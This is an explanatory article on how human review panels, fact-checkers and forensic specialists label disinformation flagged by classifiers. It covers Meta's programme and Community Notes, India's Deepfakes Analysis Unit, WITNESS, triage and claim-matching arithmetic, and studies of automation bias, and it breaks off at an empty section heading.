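# Human review panels in automated disinformation detection and classification

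## What is a human review panel for disinformation labels?

A human review panel for disinformation is a group of two or more people who judge a suspect online claim under stated rules and decide how to label it. Software or members of the public usually flag the claim for review. The reviewers may be professional fact-checkers, doctors or other subject experts, specialists who examine video and sound for signs of forgery, or ordinary platform users.

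India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit does this on a small scale. In early 2024, Meta announced a WhatsApp helpline with the Misinformation Combat Alliance, the Indian body behind the unit. Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) invited people to forward audio notes and videos to be checked for AI-generated content. The unit runs detection tools on each submission. If at least three tools indicate AI manipulation, the unit sends the clip to outside forensic specialists, according to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2024). Once it has their analysis, it writes a report identifying the clip as synthetic or authentic, posts the report on its website and sends it to the person who asked. Fact-checkers at 12 media organisations also get the analysis. Business Today (2024) reported that one clip from the 2024 general election combined altered audio with a mouth regenerated by AI to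 match the new words.

The person who forwards a clip raises a *flag*, a signal that a claim may need checking. A flag can also come from a *classifier*, a model that scores how likely content is to be false, misleading or synthetic. The unit's detection tools are classifiers. The *label* is the category the claim is given, such as false, missing context or AI-generated, which a platform shows or acts on. Anyone who thinks the label is wrong can file an *appeal*, a request for the same reviewers or another body to reconsider it.

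A flag from detection software marks content as suspicious but does not establish that it is deceptive. In one case that Tech Policy Press recounted in a review of 2025, experts found that the suspicious features were standard editing overlays and involved no deception. Using the software's score as the label would have recorded an ordinary edit as a fake.

### Falsity and intent

*Misinformation* is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. *Disinformation* is misinformation that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Reviewers can seldom observe that intent.

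Reviewers can usually test whether content is false by looking for evidence. Meta's *How fact-checking works* says that reviewers in its fact-checking programme may call sources, consult public data or authenticate images and videos. These tests sometimes fail. Full Fact's *What's the harm?*, a study by the British fact-checking charity and the University of Westminster, covered 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. It found that audio-only fakes remain especially hard to verify with certainty, and that only 36 of the items carried a watermark, the strongest evidence of origin.

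Intent is harder to establish, as a clip from January 2026 illustrates. Surinder Choudhary, deputy chief minister of Jammu and Kashmir, seemed to call Prime Minister Narendra Modi an agent of the ISI, Pakistan's intelligence service. CyberPeace's *Digitally Manipulated Video Misrepresents Surinder Choudhary’s Remarks on PM Modi* (2026) traced the footage to a real media appearance. An audio detector indicated that AI had generated part of the voice, and the Indian organisation's fact-checking desk labelled the video digitally manipulated. This settles that Choudhary did not make the remark, but not who made the soundtrack or whether the users who shared it knew it was fake. The maker very probably meant to deceive, while many of the sharers presumably believed what they heard. The same file could therefore be disinformation when one user posts it and misinformation when another does.

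Meta's ratings don't assess whether a poster intended to deceive. Fact-checkers choose among False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire and True, and Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* defines these by whether content has a basis in fact and whether it could mislead people. Satire comes closest to a test of purpose, since it covers irony or exaggeration used to criticize, but reviewers must still consider what a reasonable user would understand. Meta's software also copies notices onto identical and nearly identical posts no matter who posted them, so a label can't be a finding about the poster's intent. Penalties for accounts depend on how often they share content rated False or Altered, regardless of why they share it.

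Full Fact instead assessed claims by their potential harm, also without considering the maker's motive. Its model has three steps: whether a claim creates a substantively false understanding, whether enough people believe it for it to have a specific consequence, and whether those believers have the capacity and motivation to act. Of the 112 items, 94 passed the first step and 46 passed all three.

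Evidence of intent tends to come from outside the video. In late 2025, AI-made videos of young women calling for Poland to leave the European Union spread widely. Polish authorities judged them to be a Russian disinformation operation and asked the European Commission to investigate, and TikTok removed the videos and the connected profiles, according to tportal's *Nasljednici Wagnerove 'tvornice trolova' sada koriste novu tehnologiju za sijanje kaosa*. The view that Poland should leave the EU is an opinion, not a false claim. The speakers were fake, but the videos were disinformation because of the operation behind them. Proving such an operation requires account records, payments or signs of coordination, which platforms and states can often obtain but fact-checkers mostly cannot. Gathering this evidence is also slow. British law obliges platforms to remove content that someone can prove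 to be foreign manipulation, but experts complain that the procedures often take too long when a video can go viral within hours.

Facebook divided the work this way from the start, when Adam Mosseri, then head of its News Feed, announced its fact-checking partnerships in *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* (Mosseri, 2016). Outside organisations would judge the stories, while Facebook would analyse publishers' sites and pursue spammers who posed as news outlets for money. The fact-checkers had no part in working out who was acting in bad faith. What people call a disinformation label therefore nearly always concerns whether a story is false.

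### Four bodies that people confuse

If a platform had shown the Choudhary clip to every kind of human reviewer it might use, they would not all have faced the same question.

A paid moderator would ask whether the post breaks the platform's rules. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) describes contractors whom a company hires and trains on its policy, and who work with detailed guidelines and very little time. They consider whether a post is true only where a rule mentions truth. Meta removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes (Meta, *Community Notes*), but it does not remove a post just because a fact-checker has rated it (Meta, *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*). Meta employees told The Guardian in November 2026 that AI was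 replacing human moderators and that some teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). Meta says people will still make the most complex decisions.

An expert panel would ask whether Choudhary said those words. Its members might be fact-checkers or, for a medical rumour, health professionals. For a suspect recording, they might be forensic analysts. The human rights organisation WITNESS connects such analysts with journalists through its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which it describes in *Our Work on AI*.

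A lay jury would consider the same question, but its members have no professional expertise and are selected by lot, by quota or by a test. Pan and colleagues found the closest working equivalents on the Chinese platform Weibo and in the video game League of Legends. Researchers have also tested how the public reacts to hypothetical juries. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), the juries had 3, 30 or 3,000 members, drawn from a nationally representative pool, the platform's own users or a politically balanced group. Some had first passed a test of news knowledge. Selection separates a jury from crowd notes, whose contributors volunteer and pick their own posts.

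An appeal body reviews whether somebody else's decision was right. The best-known example is the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation. According to The Indian Express' *Why Meta may delay Community Notes rollout in India*, Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual cases but only has to reply to its policy recommendations, within 60 days. Not every appeal needs a standing body. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, describes a simpler route in Meta's programme, where people could contest a rating, or correct the post and get the rating lifted.

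Researchers also mix these bodies up. Pan and colleagues put Meta's outside fact-checkers and the Oversight Board into one class, "expert panels". That is defensible in a study of how users respond to expertise. But the fact-checkers judge whether claims are true, while the Board reviews Meta's decisions about posts, and a person could easily trust one and not the other.

### What panels promise

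Platforms and fact-checkers have made three claims for panels. None of them is true by definition, and each can fail separately.

Human reviewers only partly control the label. Meta says that fact-checkers rate content independently and that it never changes their ratings. But Meta defines the ratings, its technology picks out many of the posts, and it may show a post lower in the feed before anyone has reviewed it. The company has also limited what reviewers may judge. The Dutch news site NU.nl left the fact-checking programme in 2019 because Facebook did not allow checks on politicians and parties, according to Tweakers' *Meta gaat stoppen met factchecken en stapt over naar communitynotes*.

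Panels are also supposed to know more than a classifier or an average user. For this, Meta relies on certification by the International Fact-Checking Network, which the Poynter Institute, an American journalism non-profit, founded in 2015. Gazeta's *Como funciona checagem de fake news no Facebook e Instagram* summarizes the criteria as non-partisanship, an honest corrections policy and transparency about sources, funding and method. These rules of conduct make good work more likely, but they do not measure how often a fact-checker is right. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disputed even the experts' conduct, calling them too biased and saying that the bias appeared in what they chose to check and how.

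The third claim is that someone is accountable for the result. Mosseri wrote in 2016 that Facebook "cannot become arbiters of truth ourselves", and Meta still said in 2021 that a private company should not decide what is true or false. Leaving the judgment to outside fact-checkers may make someone accountable for it. It may also let each side blame the other, since the fact-checker issues the rating and Meta imposes the consequences. A team from Leiden University joined the Dutch programme in 2017 and left a year later, after a dispute with Facebook over legal liability.

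### From 2016 to the end of 2026

Facebook's programme began in December 2016 with ABC News, the Associated Press, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and Snopes. The fact-checkers investigated dubious stories listed on a dashboard, which drew on user reports and other signals, such as people deleting stories they had posted. At least two organisations had to mark a story as disputed before a banner appeared under it, according to The Verge Today (2016). This rule made the programme a panel in the strict sense. Meta's later description of the programme includes no second vote. Under that description, a post can lose reach once "a fact-checker" has rated it, so the number of people behind a rating depends on each organisation's own procedures.

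The programme grew and spread abroad over the next eight years. On 7 January 2025, the date given in the Oversight Board's later opinion on the change, Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and introduce Community Notes, in which users write and rate short notes on posts. Meta began testing the notes in March. Three weeks later, the first notes appeared in public and the American programme closed, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, wrote that there would be "no new fact checks and no fact checkers", in a post quoted in Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday*. An opinion article in The Jakarta Post argued in September 2026 that other platforms had followed Meta, voluntary funding had dried up and the fact-checking community had shrunk. The midterm elections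 of November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote since the closure (Mantzarlis, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, 2026).

Review panels still operate outside the United States. In July 2025 the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation, which covers Facebook and Instagram, became part of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, and it now involves annual audits, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*. XYZ's *Zuckerberg zmienia zdanie w kwestii cenzury?* reported that Meta said early in 2026 that it had no concrete plans to end fact-checking in Poland or its other European markets. In six months, fact-checkers' work allowed Meta to label about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU, according to Angie Drobnic Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking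 Network, cited in The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. Software must have attached nearly all of those labels by matching copies of posts already checked, since no group of reviewers could read that many.

European pressure has also added fact-checking work. In July 2026, nearly 100 people died in a surge at the border of Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, and the next month Meta and TikTok agreed to fact-check misinformation about the border, according to *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026).

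The panels look least secure in Latin America. On 9 September 2026 Meta began to test Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, leaving out Brazil. Fact-checking continues there during the test, but Meta intends to end it once it is confident that the notes work, though it has set no date. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) replied a day later that Meta should not treat notes as a direct replacement, in part because notes often rely on fact-checking. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that in October the news agency AFP was still checking claims for Meta in 26 languages, including Latin American ones. Meta has announced no change for India, but its fact-checking partners there depend heavily on its payments, and many would struggle to survive if the programme ended.

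## How does a flagged or submitted claim become a label?

A claim can go through eight steps on its way to a label and the resulting penalties. At *intake*, a user, a classifier or a fact-checker flags the claim. *Triage* ranks flagged claims to determine which ones reach reviewers, and in what order. A reviewer then gathers evidence and forms an individual judgment. If there is a panel, its members combine their judgments into a decision, which sets the label. *Claim matching* software extends that decision to other posts that make the same claim or carry the same media. The final step is *enforcement*, which is any action the platform takes on the post or account as a result, such as showing the post to fewer people.

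People make most of the decisions in the middle steps, while machines do more of the work at the start and the end, where there are too many posts for people to read. The table compares Meta's programme with India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit and WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force.

| Step | Meta's programme | Deepfakes Analysis Unit | Deepfakes Rapid Response Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
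| Intake | Both: software and users flag posts, and fact-checkers find their own | Person: a WhatsApp user forwards a clip | Person: a journalist or fact-checker escalates a clip |
| Triage | Both: software fills the queue, and fact-checkers choose from it | Both: staff look for signs of AI, then at least three tools must agree | Person: the journalist or fact-checker decides that the clip needs outside analysis |
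| Evidence | Person: a fact-checker | Both: detection tools, then forensic specialists | Both: forensic specialists using detection tools |
| Individual judgment | Person: a fact-checker | Person: a forensic specialist | Person: a forensic specialist |
| Panel decision | Meta requires none | Person: staff draw the analyses together | Person: WITNESS puts the experts' findings into plain language |
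| Label | Person: the fact-checker picks one of Meta's ratings | Person: staff publish an assessment | Person: the journalist or fact-checker decides what to publish |
| Claim matching | Machine | Not in its published workflow | Not in its published workflow |
| Enforcement | Mostly machine: Meta applies preset penalties | None of its own | None of its own |

### Meta's fact-checking programme

In many countries, Meta uses software to pick out likely misinformation for fact-checkers to review, based on signals such as users' "false information" reports and comments that express disbelief. Fact-checkers also find posts on their own. Meta may demote a post before they review it.

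Fact-checkers choose which of these claims to check, within limits that Meta sets. They prioritize provably false claims that are timely, trending and consequential, according to Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*. Meta's *content fact checkers prioritize* excludes politicians' own speech, claims that were true when written, and opinions that don't spread false information. A fact-checker can therefore rate a fake clip of a minister, but not a genuine clip of the minister saying something false.

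The fact-checker then picks one of six ratings. Meta's definitions date from May 2024, and its account of the consequences from April 2025.

| Rating | When it applies | What Meta does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False | The content has no basis in fact, such as a fake quote or a real photo offered as proof of an unrelated event | Adds a notice, cuts distribution sharply, stops recommending the post and rejects it as an advertisement |
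| Altered | Someone has edited or generated media in a way that could mislead, such as a video of a speech that never took place | The same as for False |
| Partly False | The content has some factual errors, such as a miscalculated budget, or mixes true and false claims | The same, but with a smaller cut in distribution |
| Missing Context | The content implies a false claim without stating it, for instance by using data selectively | Adds a notice, stops recommending the post and rejects it as an advertisement |
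| Satire | The content uses irony or exaggeration that a reasonable user might not recognise at once | Adds no label, but attaches the fact-checker's article on Facebook |
| True | The content is neither inaccurate nor misleading | The same as for Satire |

Posts rated Missing Context generally keep their normal distribution, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*. AI-made media don't count as Altered if they already carry one of Meta's AI labels, but fact-checkers can still rate a separate false claim in the same post.

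Meta restricts an account for 90 days if it repeatedly posts content rated False or Altered. During that time, Meta ranks all the account's posts lower, including accurate ones, and may warn people who try to follow a Page. Pages, groups and websites also cannot advertise or earn money. If fact-checkers rate several copies of the same post within a short period, Meta may count them as one offence to give the poster fair notice.

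Repeated Partly False ratings don't lead to these account restrictions. A fact-checker deciding between False and Partly False therefore also chooses between two levels of punishment, despite having no formal say in penalties. A post with several claims counts as Partly False if the false ones "do not predominate", and two careful people could easily disagree about that. A poster who objects has to contest the rating.

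In April 2025 the programme had more than 90 partner organisations working in more than 60 languages, all for audiences outside the United States. Meta pays dozens of media outlets and other organisations for this work, according to Boursorama's *Meta teste les notes des internautes en Amérique latine*. Under an older rule in Instagram's *Reducing the distribution of false information*, a label appeared to everyone in the world who saw the content. Meta has since stopped showing fact-checkers' labels to people in the United States, so a hoax that carries a warning in other countries can appear there without one.

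Geekweek's *Nowy plan Mety wywołał oburzenie ekspertów. Użytkownicy ocenią, co jest prawdą* reported that the Latin American test of Community Notes hasn't yet reduced the programme's reach, and that users there can't see the notes during the test.

### A WhatsApp clip in India

Raina, who heads the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, gives the fullest account of its workflow in *Year of elections* (World Economic Forum, August 2024). The details may have changed since.

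A bot guides WhatsApp users through the submission. The unit accepts audio and video but not still images. Staff review every file, but they run detection tools only when they suspect that AI was used. They use several tools, some from partners and some free. The unit sends a file to the forensic specialists only if at least three tools indicate AI manipulation, and it publishes its assessment after the specialists reply.

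The three-tool rule saves the specialists time, but it can also keep good fakes from reaching them. For example, if the unit ran five tools that each wrongly flagged 10% of genuine recordings, and their mistakes were independent, three or more would flag the same genuine recording less than 1% of the time. If each tool caught 60% of a certain kind of fake, three or more would flag about 68% of those fakes. But if each caught only 40%, the rule would pass on about 32%, fewer than a single tool would catch. Real tools tend to fail on the same recordings, so the rule probably protects less against false alarms than this calculation suggests.

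Raina identified audio as the weak point. Tools have difficulty detecting AI-generated speech mixed with music or background noise, and during the 2024 election the unit saw more videos with synthetic soundtracks than full deepfakes. The threshold is therefore most likely to hold back the type of fake the unit receives most often.

The unit's assessment is narrower than a fact-checker's rating. The unit sorts clips into deepfakes, made with AI; cheapfakes, made with basic editing software; and material that is manipulated or AI-generated. AI-generated material doesn't count as a deepfake if it is harmless or has the consent of the person shown. Raina described the unit's mandate as "to verify and not fact-check", so a genuine recording of someone telling a lie would pass as authentic. To cover such cases, the unit includes its media partners' fact-checks in its reply.

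The unit cannot label the clip as it circulates on WhatsApp, so the user who asked has to pass the assessment on. Other companies sometimes act on the unit's findings. After the unit reported clips to ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, ElevenLabs banned a series of users who had misused its tools.

### An escalated case at WITNESS

WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 and has since taken cases from countries including India, Mexico, Ghana, Sudan, Ukraine, Venezuela and Georgia. According to WITNESS's *Deepfake Rapid Response Force*, the service exists because local journalists can't reach forensic experts, the available tools are unreliable, and their results are hard to interpret.

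A case begins when a journalist or fact-checker escalates a suspicious recording. WITNESS passes it to teams specialising in media forensics and AI-generated media, who analyse it with their own tools. WITNESS then rewrites their findings in language a fact-checker can use, including the methods and their limits. The methods and limits matter because a detection score means little to someone who doesn't know what material the tool was trained on. The journalist or fact-checker then decides what to publish.

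Some of the most advanced detection tools failed or gave unreliable results in 36% of the cases WITNESS analysed for its 2025 report on such tools, according to its *Overview of TRIED*. TRIED is WITNESS's benchmark for judging detection tools. Audio recordings made up 64% of the cases, video 31% and images 5%. Common problems were heavy compression, background noise and too little training data resembling the person or language in the recording. In one case, experts couldn't reach a conclusion about a leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures because the file was of poor quality and had music in the background.

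Journalists presumably escalate the recordings they can't settle themselves, so these cases are likely to be harder than average, and the detectors' 36% failure rate on them doesn't apply to everything online. These are also the cases in which a panel most needs help. In 33% of them, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing related accounts.

### Three newsrooms, three kinds of verdict

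*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) showed that three fact-checking organisations have used quite different methods to reach a verdict from evidence such as forensic findings and documents. The work is a doctoral thesis, defended in May 2023 and revised in June 2025. It draws on the organisations' own earlier descriptions, so it may not reflect how they work in late 2026.

PolitiFact's editors chose each rating by majority vote, on a six-point scale from True to Pants on Fire. They asked whether the statement was literally true, whether it could be read another way, whether the speaker had provided evidence, and how PolitiFact had handled similar statements before. Soprano counted four people in the process. The question about earlier statements works like precedent in a court. It should make ratings more consistent, although it could also preserve an old mistake.

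At RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia, the director approved a claim for checking, and a researcher consulted experts in the field and sometimes the speaker. An experienced fact-checker then challenged the draft and looked for missing evidence. The two revised it until the fact-checker was satisfied, and the whole team discussed the final verdict.

FactCheck.org did not rate claims. Its staff asked the speaker to support the claim, searched trusted sources if the speaker did not, and published what they found. Four people usually reviewed the article: a line editor, a copy editor, a fact-checker and the director of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the research centre that FactCheck.org belongs to.

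Only PolitiFact's method produced a countable vote. At the other two newsrooms, several people could stop an error, but a reader could not tell whether those people had disagreed. None of the three methods led directly to a Meta rating. PolitiFact's scale had no category for satire or altered media, and FactCheck.org's articles had no categories at all. Someone had to translate the newsroom's conclusion into one of Meta's terms before Meta could act on it.

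### What triage keeps from the panel

This work applies only to claims that reach a reviewer. An example with illustrative numbers shows how few claims that can be.

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are false. A classifier flags 80% of the false posts and 2% of the rest.

- False posts flagged: 80% of 5,000 = 4,000
- Other posts flagged by mistake: 2% of 995,000 = 19,900
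- All flags: 23,900, of which 4,000, or 16.7%, are false posts

Five out of six flags are mistakes, even though the classifier seems good. False posts are so rare that a small error rate on the other posts produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

Suppose a panel can judge 500 posts. If it picks flags at random, it will find about 84 false posts. It won't see the other 23,400 flags, which include about 3,916 false posts, or the 1,000 false posts that the classifier missed. Over 98% of the false posts will escape review, even if the panel makes no mistakes. With perfect triage, all 500 posts it judged would be false, but another 4,500 false posts would still escape.

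Platforms can tune the classifier to raise fewer false alarms, but then it misses more false posts. If a stricter version catches only 50% of the false posts and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest, it raises 4,490 flags, of which 2,500, or about 56%, are false posts. The panel now finds about 278 false posts instead of 84, but half of all the false posts never enter the queue. In *WiseDex*, a research proposal for improving how platforms find misinformation, Resnick and Berinsky write that platforms have tended to accept this tradeoff because a general classifier set to catch most misinformation would overwhelm the reviewers.

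The example also shows why a high accuracy score can mislead. The first classifier is right on 97.9% of posts, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 99.5%. In *SoK*, Xiao and Mayer (2023) reviewed 248 papers on automated misinformation detection, and they later extended the survey to work from 2024. About 70% of the papers that reported performance claimed more than 80% accuracy on at least one task. But the test data often didn't resemble what platforms face, and the methods did poorly on topics outside their training data. Xiao and Mayer concluded that fully automated detection had limited efficacy against misinformation written by people. They left a fuller discussion of large language models to later work, so their review offers little evidence about the newest systems.

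Reviewers can avoid some of the loss by checking claims before they check posts. Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Evaluation for Early Misinformation Detection*, tried this on tweets from 2020 about supposed COVID-19 cures. Their software extracted the name of each cure, set aside approved treatments and ranked the rest by how sharply discussion of them was rising. People checked the top 50 claims and found 18% misleading. The software then looked for tweets that supported the misleading claims, and people judged a sample of these and found that 65% broke Twitter's policy.

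The second figure is higher because people had already discarded the harmless claims. Mendes and colleagues calculated the yield per hour as

violations found ÷ (claims checked × time per claim + tweets checked × time per tweet).

Checking a claim takes time too, but one check can rule out every tweet that repeats it. An annotator could confirm 124 violations an hour on average. The system also flagged half of the new misleading claims before any news article had debunked them. It flagged ivermectin, an anti-parasitic drug, five days before the American drug regulator warned people not to take the version made for animals. The test's weakness is its narrow subject, because software can easily extract claims of the form "X cures COVID-19", and most political claims have no such fixed form.

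### How one verdict spreads

Claim matching lets a small panel cover more flagged posts. If each claim in the first triage example appeared in 40 flagged posts, the 23,900 flags would reduce to about 600 claims, and 500 judgments would cover five-sixths of them.

Matching spreads errors in the same way. Suppose a panel judges 500 claims, each with 200 copies, and gets 95% of them right. The 25 wrong verdicts would put wrong labels on 5,000 posts. That is still 5% of the posts, but real claims vary in how many copies they have. If one of the 25 mistakes concerned a claim with 40,000 copies, it would cause over eight times as many wrong labels as the other 24 together. Triage makes this more likely because it favours the claims spreading fastest. A wrong False rating from one fact-checker could reduce the reach of every copy, and if Meta counts matched copies towards its account penalties,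 people who had no contact with the fact-checker could lose advertising income.

A correct verdict can also be applied to the wrong post. Meta reduces this risk by applying verdicts only to identical and nearly identical posts, since small differences in wording can change whether a claim is true. Instagram matches images automatically. Images are difficult because an authentic photograph can receive a False rating when someone presents it as proof of an unrelated event. Software that compared only the pictures could not distinguish that post from one with the same photograph and an accurate caption.

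With cautious matching, a reworded hoax can escape its label. Resnick and Berinsky proposed a middle course, a database holding a profile of each false claim, with search terms in several languages and examples of posts that do and don't make the claim. Software would suggest a match, and a human reviewer would confirm it. They expected this to be quicker and more consistent than asking reviewers to remember a long rulebook. It would also put a person back into the one step that Meta leaves entirely to machines, but it would add to the reviewers' queue.

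### Gaps between languages

Triage works less well in some languages than in others. In one sample cited by Resnick and Berinsky, Facebook failed to label 29% of English-language misinformation, 70% of the Spanish and 68% of the Italian. These figures are from before the EU's Digital Services Act took effect, and Meta may have improved since. Resnick and Berinsky attribute part of the gap to keyword searches, which platform staff rarely ran in languages other than English.

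The problem persists in the related work of enforcing platform rules. Meta employees said in November 2026 that automated moderation misreads context most often outside English, according to Infobae. Meta replied that its latest systems make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers on average, but the figure comes from internal tests that nobody outside the company has verified. An average can also hide poor results in smaller languages.

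Even when fact-checkers speak a language, they have to find suspicious posts themselves if the software doesn't recognise them, and monitoring broadcasts and social media by hand takes hours. Full Fact tested whether its AI tools could reduce this work in Arabic. Between 2023 and 2025, it offered them to members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network, after fact-checkers had helped adapt them to regional dialects. More than 25 organisations used the tools, and 15 completed surveys before and after using them.

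In Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026), 13 of those 15 organisations said the tools had significantly sped up their work and made it easier to find claims worth checking. Thirteen could monitor more media outlets, and twelve could check speeches live, including seven that could not do so before. Before using the tools, only one organisation typically spent less than an hour a day on monitoring. With them, eight could extract claims in under an hour.

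The survey results are users' own reports, collected by the charity that makes the tools, and organisations that disliked the tools may have been less likely to reply. The survey also measured speed and coverage, not whether the tools picked the right claims or the verdicts were correct. Still, enthusiasm alone is unlikely to explain a change as basic as being able to check a live speech.

The organisations lost access in 2025, after Google cut its funding. Many reported that their fact-checking had suffered. Rawan Damen, director of Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, which leads the network, said its specialists had gone back to slow manual work.

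## Does human review leave people in control of the label?

People control a label only if reviewers can tell when they disagree with the software and act on that disagreement before the label takes effect. Having a person sign off on the decision doesn't guarantee this. Meta's programme, India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit and WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force each give reviewers part of the control they need.

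### What control requires

Reviewers need authority to *override* the classifier, meaning that their decision stands when it differs from the software's output. Meta's fact-checkers have this authority over the rating, but not over the penalties or the matched copies. Even when the rules let reviewers accept or reject a score, the process favours acceptance if accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written justification.

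Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the classifier, such as the original footage or a phone call with the person quoted, to give them grounds for disagreeing with its score. If they see only the post and the score, they can only agree or guess. A second detection tool helps less than it seems to, because it may well fail on the same recordings as the first.

Reviewers can't use evidence unless they have the time and competence to weigh it. Their competence depends on the item under review. For example, a doctor may be well qualified to judge a claim about a vaccine but no better than anyone else at spotting a cloned voice.

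Reviewers also have to decide before the label, or any penalty attached to it, takes effect. If Meta demotes a post before review, a fact-checker can clear it later, but software was in control until then, and many people who would have seen the post will have missed it. However, if the label waits for review, a false post keeps spreading while it is in the queue.

Where these conditions are missing, reviewers just approve the machine's verdict. This can look identical to real review from outside, because in both cases a person opens an item and clicks "false", and the outcomes differ only when the machine is wrong.

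### Automation bias and the override count

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Even diligent reviewers can develop it. A reviewer who has watched a detector get 19 clips out of 20 right has good reason to expect it to be right about the next one, and checking starts to feel like wasted effort because it nearly always confirms the score. The score can also bias the check itself, because a reviewer who expects a clip to be synthetic will look for glitches, and heavily compressed video is full of them even when it is authentic.

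Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice from a machine, often after seeing it fail. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. But a reviewer who is right more often than the tool has reason to be sceptical of it when the two disagree.

Both mistakes can go unnoticed when a statistic looks good. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 items into false and not false, and gets 150 wrong. Reviewers correct 30 of those errors but also reverse 17 correct outputs.

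| | Reviewers keep the output | Reviewers override it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool was right | 833 | 17 | 850 |
| Tool was wrong | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 953 | 47 | 1,000 |

The number of wrong labels at the end is

tool's errors − errors corrected + correct outputs reversed = 150 − 30 + 17 = 137.

The reviewers made 47 overrides, which reduced the number of errors by 13. They did better than chance, since 64% of their overrides were right and overriding items at random would have been right only 15% of the time. But they let through 80% of the tool's mistakes, and accuracy rose only from 85% to 86.3%.

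We can therefore learn very little from an override rate of 4.7%. The final labels would have contained 103 errors if all 47 overrides had been corrections, and 197 if all had been mistakes. A rate of zero could occur because the tool was excellent or because reviewers never checked its labels.

A person's presence is even weaker evidence of control. People reviewed all 953 outputs that stayed in place, and 120 of those were wrong. A law that required only human participation would treat all 1,000 labels alike.

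Better software doesn't solve this. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 items, and reviewers still catch 20% of errors and reverse 2% of correct outputs. They will fix 4 errors and create about 20, so the total rises from 20 to about 36. At these rates, reviewers improve the labels only if the tool is wrong on more than about 9% of items. Real reviewers would probably override a better tool less often, but they might also catch fewer of its errors.

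### Do people notice when the tool is wrong?

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) tested this question with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Each participant rated the truthfulness of eight news items, judging each item before and after seeing an AI system's rating of it. The researchers deliberately made the AI rating wrong for two items, labeling one true story as fake and one fake story as true.

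The researchers simulated the AI and took its written explanations from human fact-checking material to represent what a future system might offer. One group of participants saw only the rating, a second also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw a short written explanation.

Crowdworkers were right 73% of the time on their own and 82% of the time after seeing the AI's rating, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time. Journalists' accuracy rose from 88% to 89%, which could easily be chance. With written explanations, the crowdworkers were nearly as accurate as the journalists.

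These averages obscure a drop in accuracy on the two mislabelled items, where both groups did worse after seeing the AI's rating. Some participants therefore moved away from an initial judgment that was closer to the truth. Journalists followed the wrong ratings less than crowdworkers did. Explanations increased trust in the system, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that written explanations also encouraged blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. Explanations can therefore help reviewers understand correct verdicts but also make them more likely to accept wrong ones.

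The study measured how far people followed the AI as

(second rating − first rating) ÷ (AI's rating − first rating),

limited to values between 0 and 1. Someone who first put a story at 20% true, saw the AI put it at 80% and settled on 50% would score 0.5. But someone who agreed with the AI from the start, and stayed there, would score 1 without having deferred to anything. The fall in accuracy between the two ratings is therefore better evidence of automation bias than this score.

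The study used only two mislabelled items, so an oddity in either could have shaped the result. The researchers also picked clear-cut stories for these items to make the AI's mistakes easier to spot, so reviewers might do worse on subtle ones. With only eight to ten journalists in each group, the study can't establish that explanations make no difference to professionals.

A larger set of experiments added pressure from other people. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, recruited lay workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge whether health headlines were true. For most headlines, people working alone in a pilot were right only 50% to 60% of the time. In the main experiments, participants saw what earlier participants had decided and an "expert" judgment that the researchers had made up.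 Some also saw an AI prediction.

In two of the three experiments the AI was always right, and it improved people's judgments even when the supposed expert contradicted it. The third experiment used fallible models, one of which was right 80% of the time. Its correct predictions raised accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations, compared with people who saw no AI, and its wrong ones lowered accuracy by 0.41. Because the model was right four times as often as it was wrong, it still raised accuracy by 0.10 overall. A model that was right only 55% of the time brought no overall benefit.

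Lu and colleagues concluded that people couldn't tell the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones. The AI also influenced judgments more than an invented expert did in all three experiments, though the gap narrowed when participants believed that someone had verified the expert's credentials. That comparison probably understates what a knowledgeable colleague could do, because the invented expert gave only a verdict and a real one could also explain it and answer questions.

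Reviewers with training and access to evidence should be less swayed by a bad score than these participants were. The journalists' results offer some support for this, but they don't suggest that training makes anyone immune.

### Correcting the machine, and working without it

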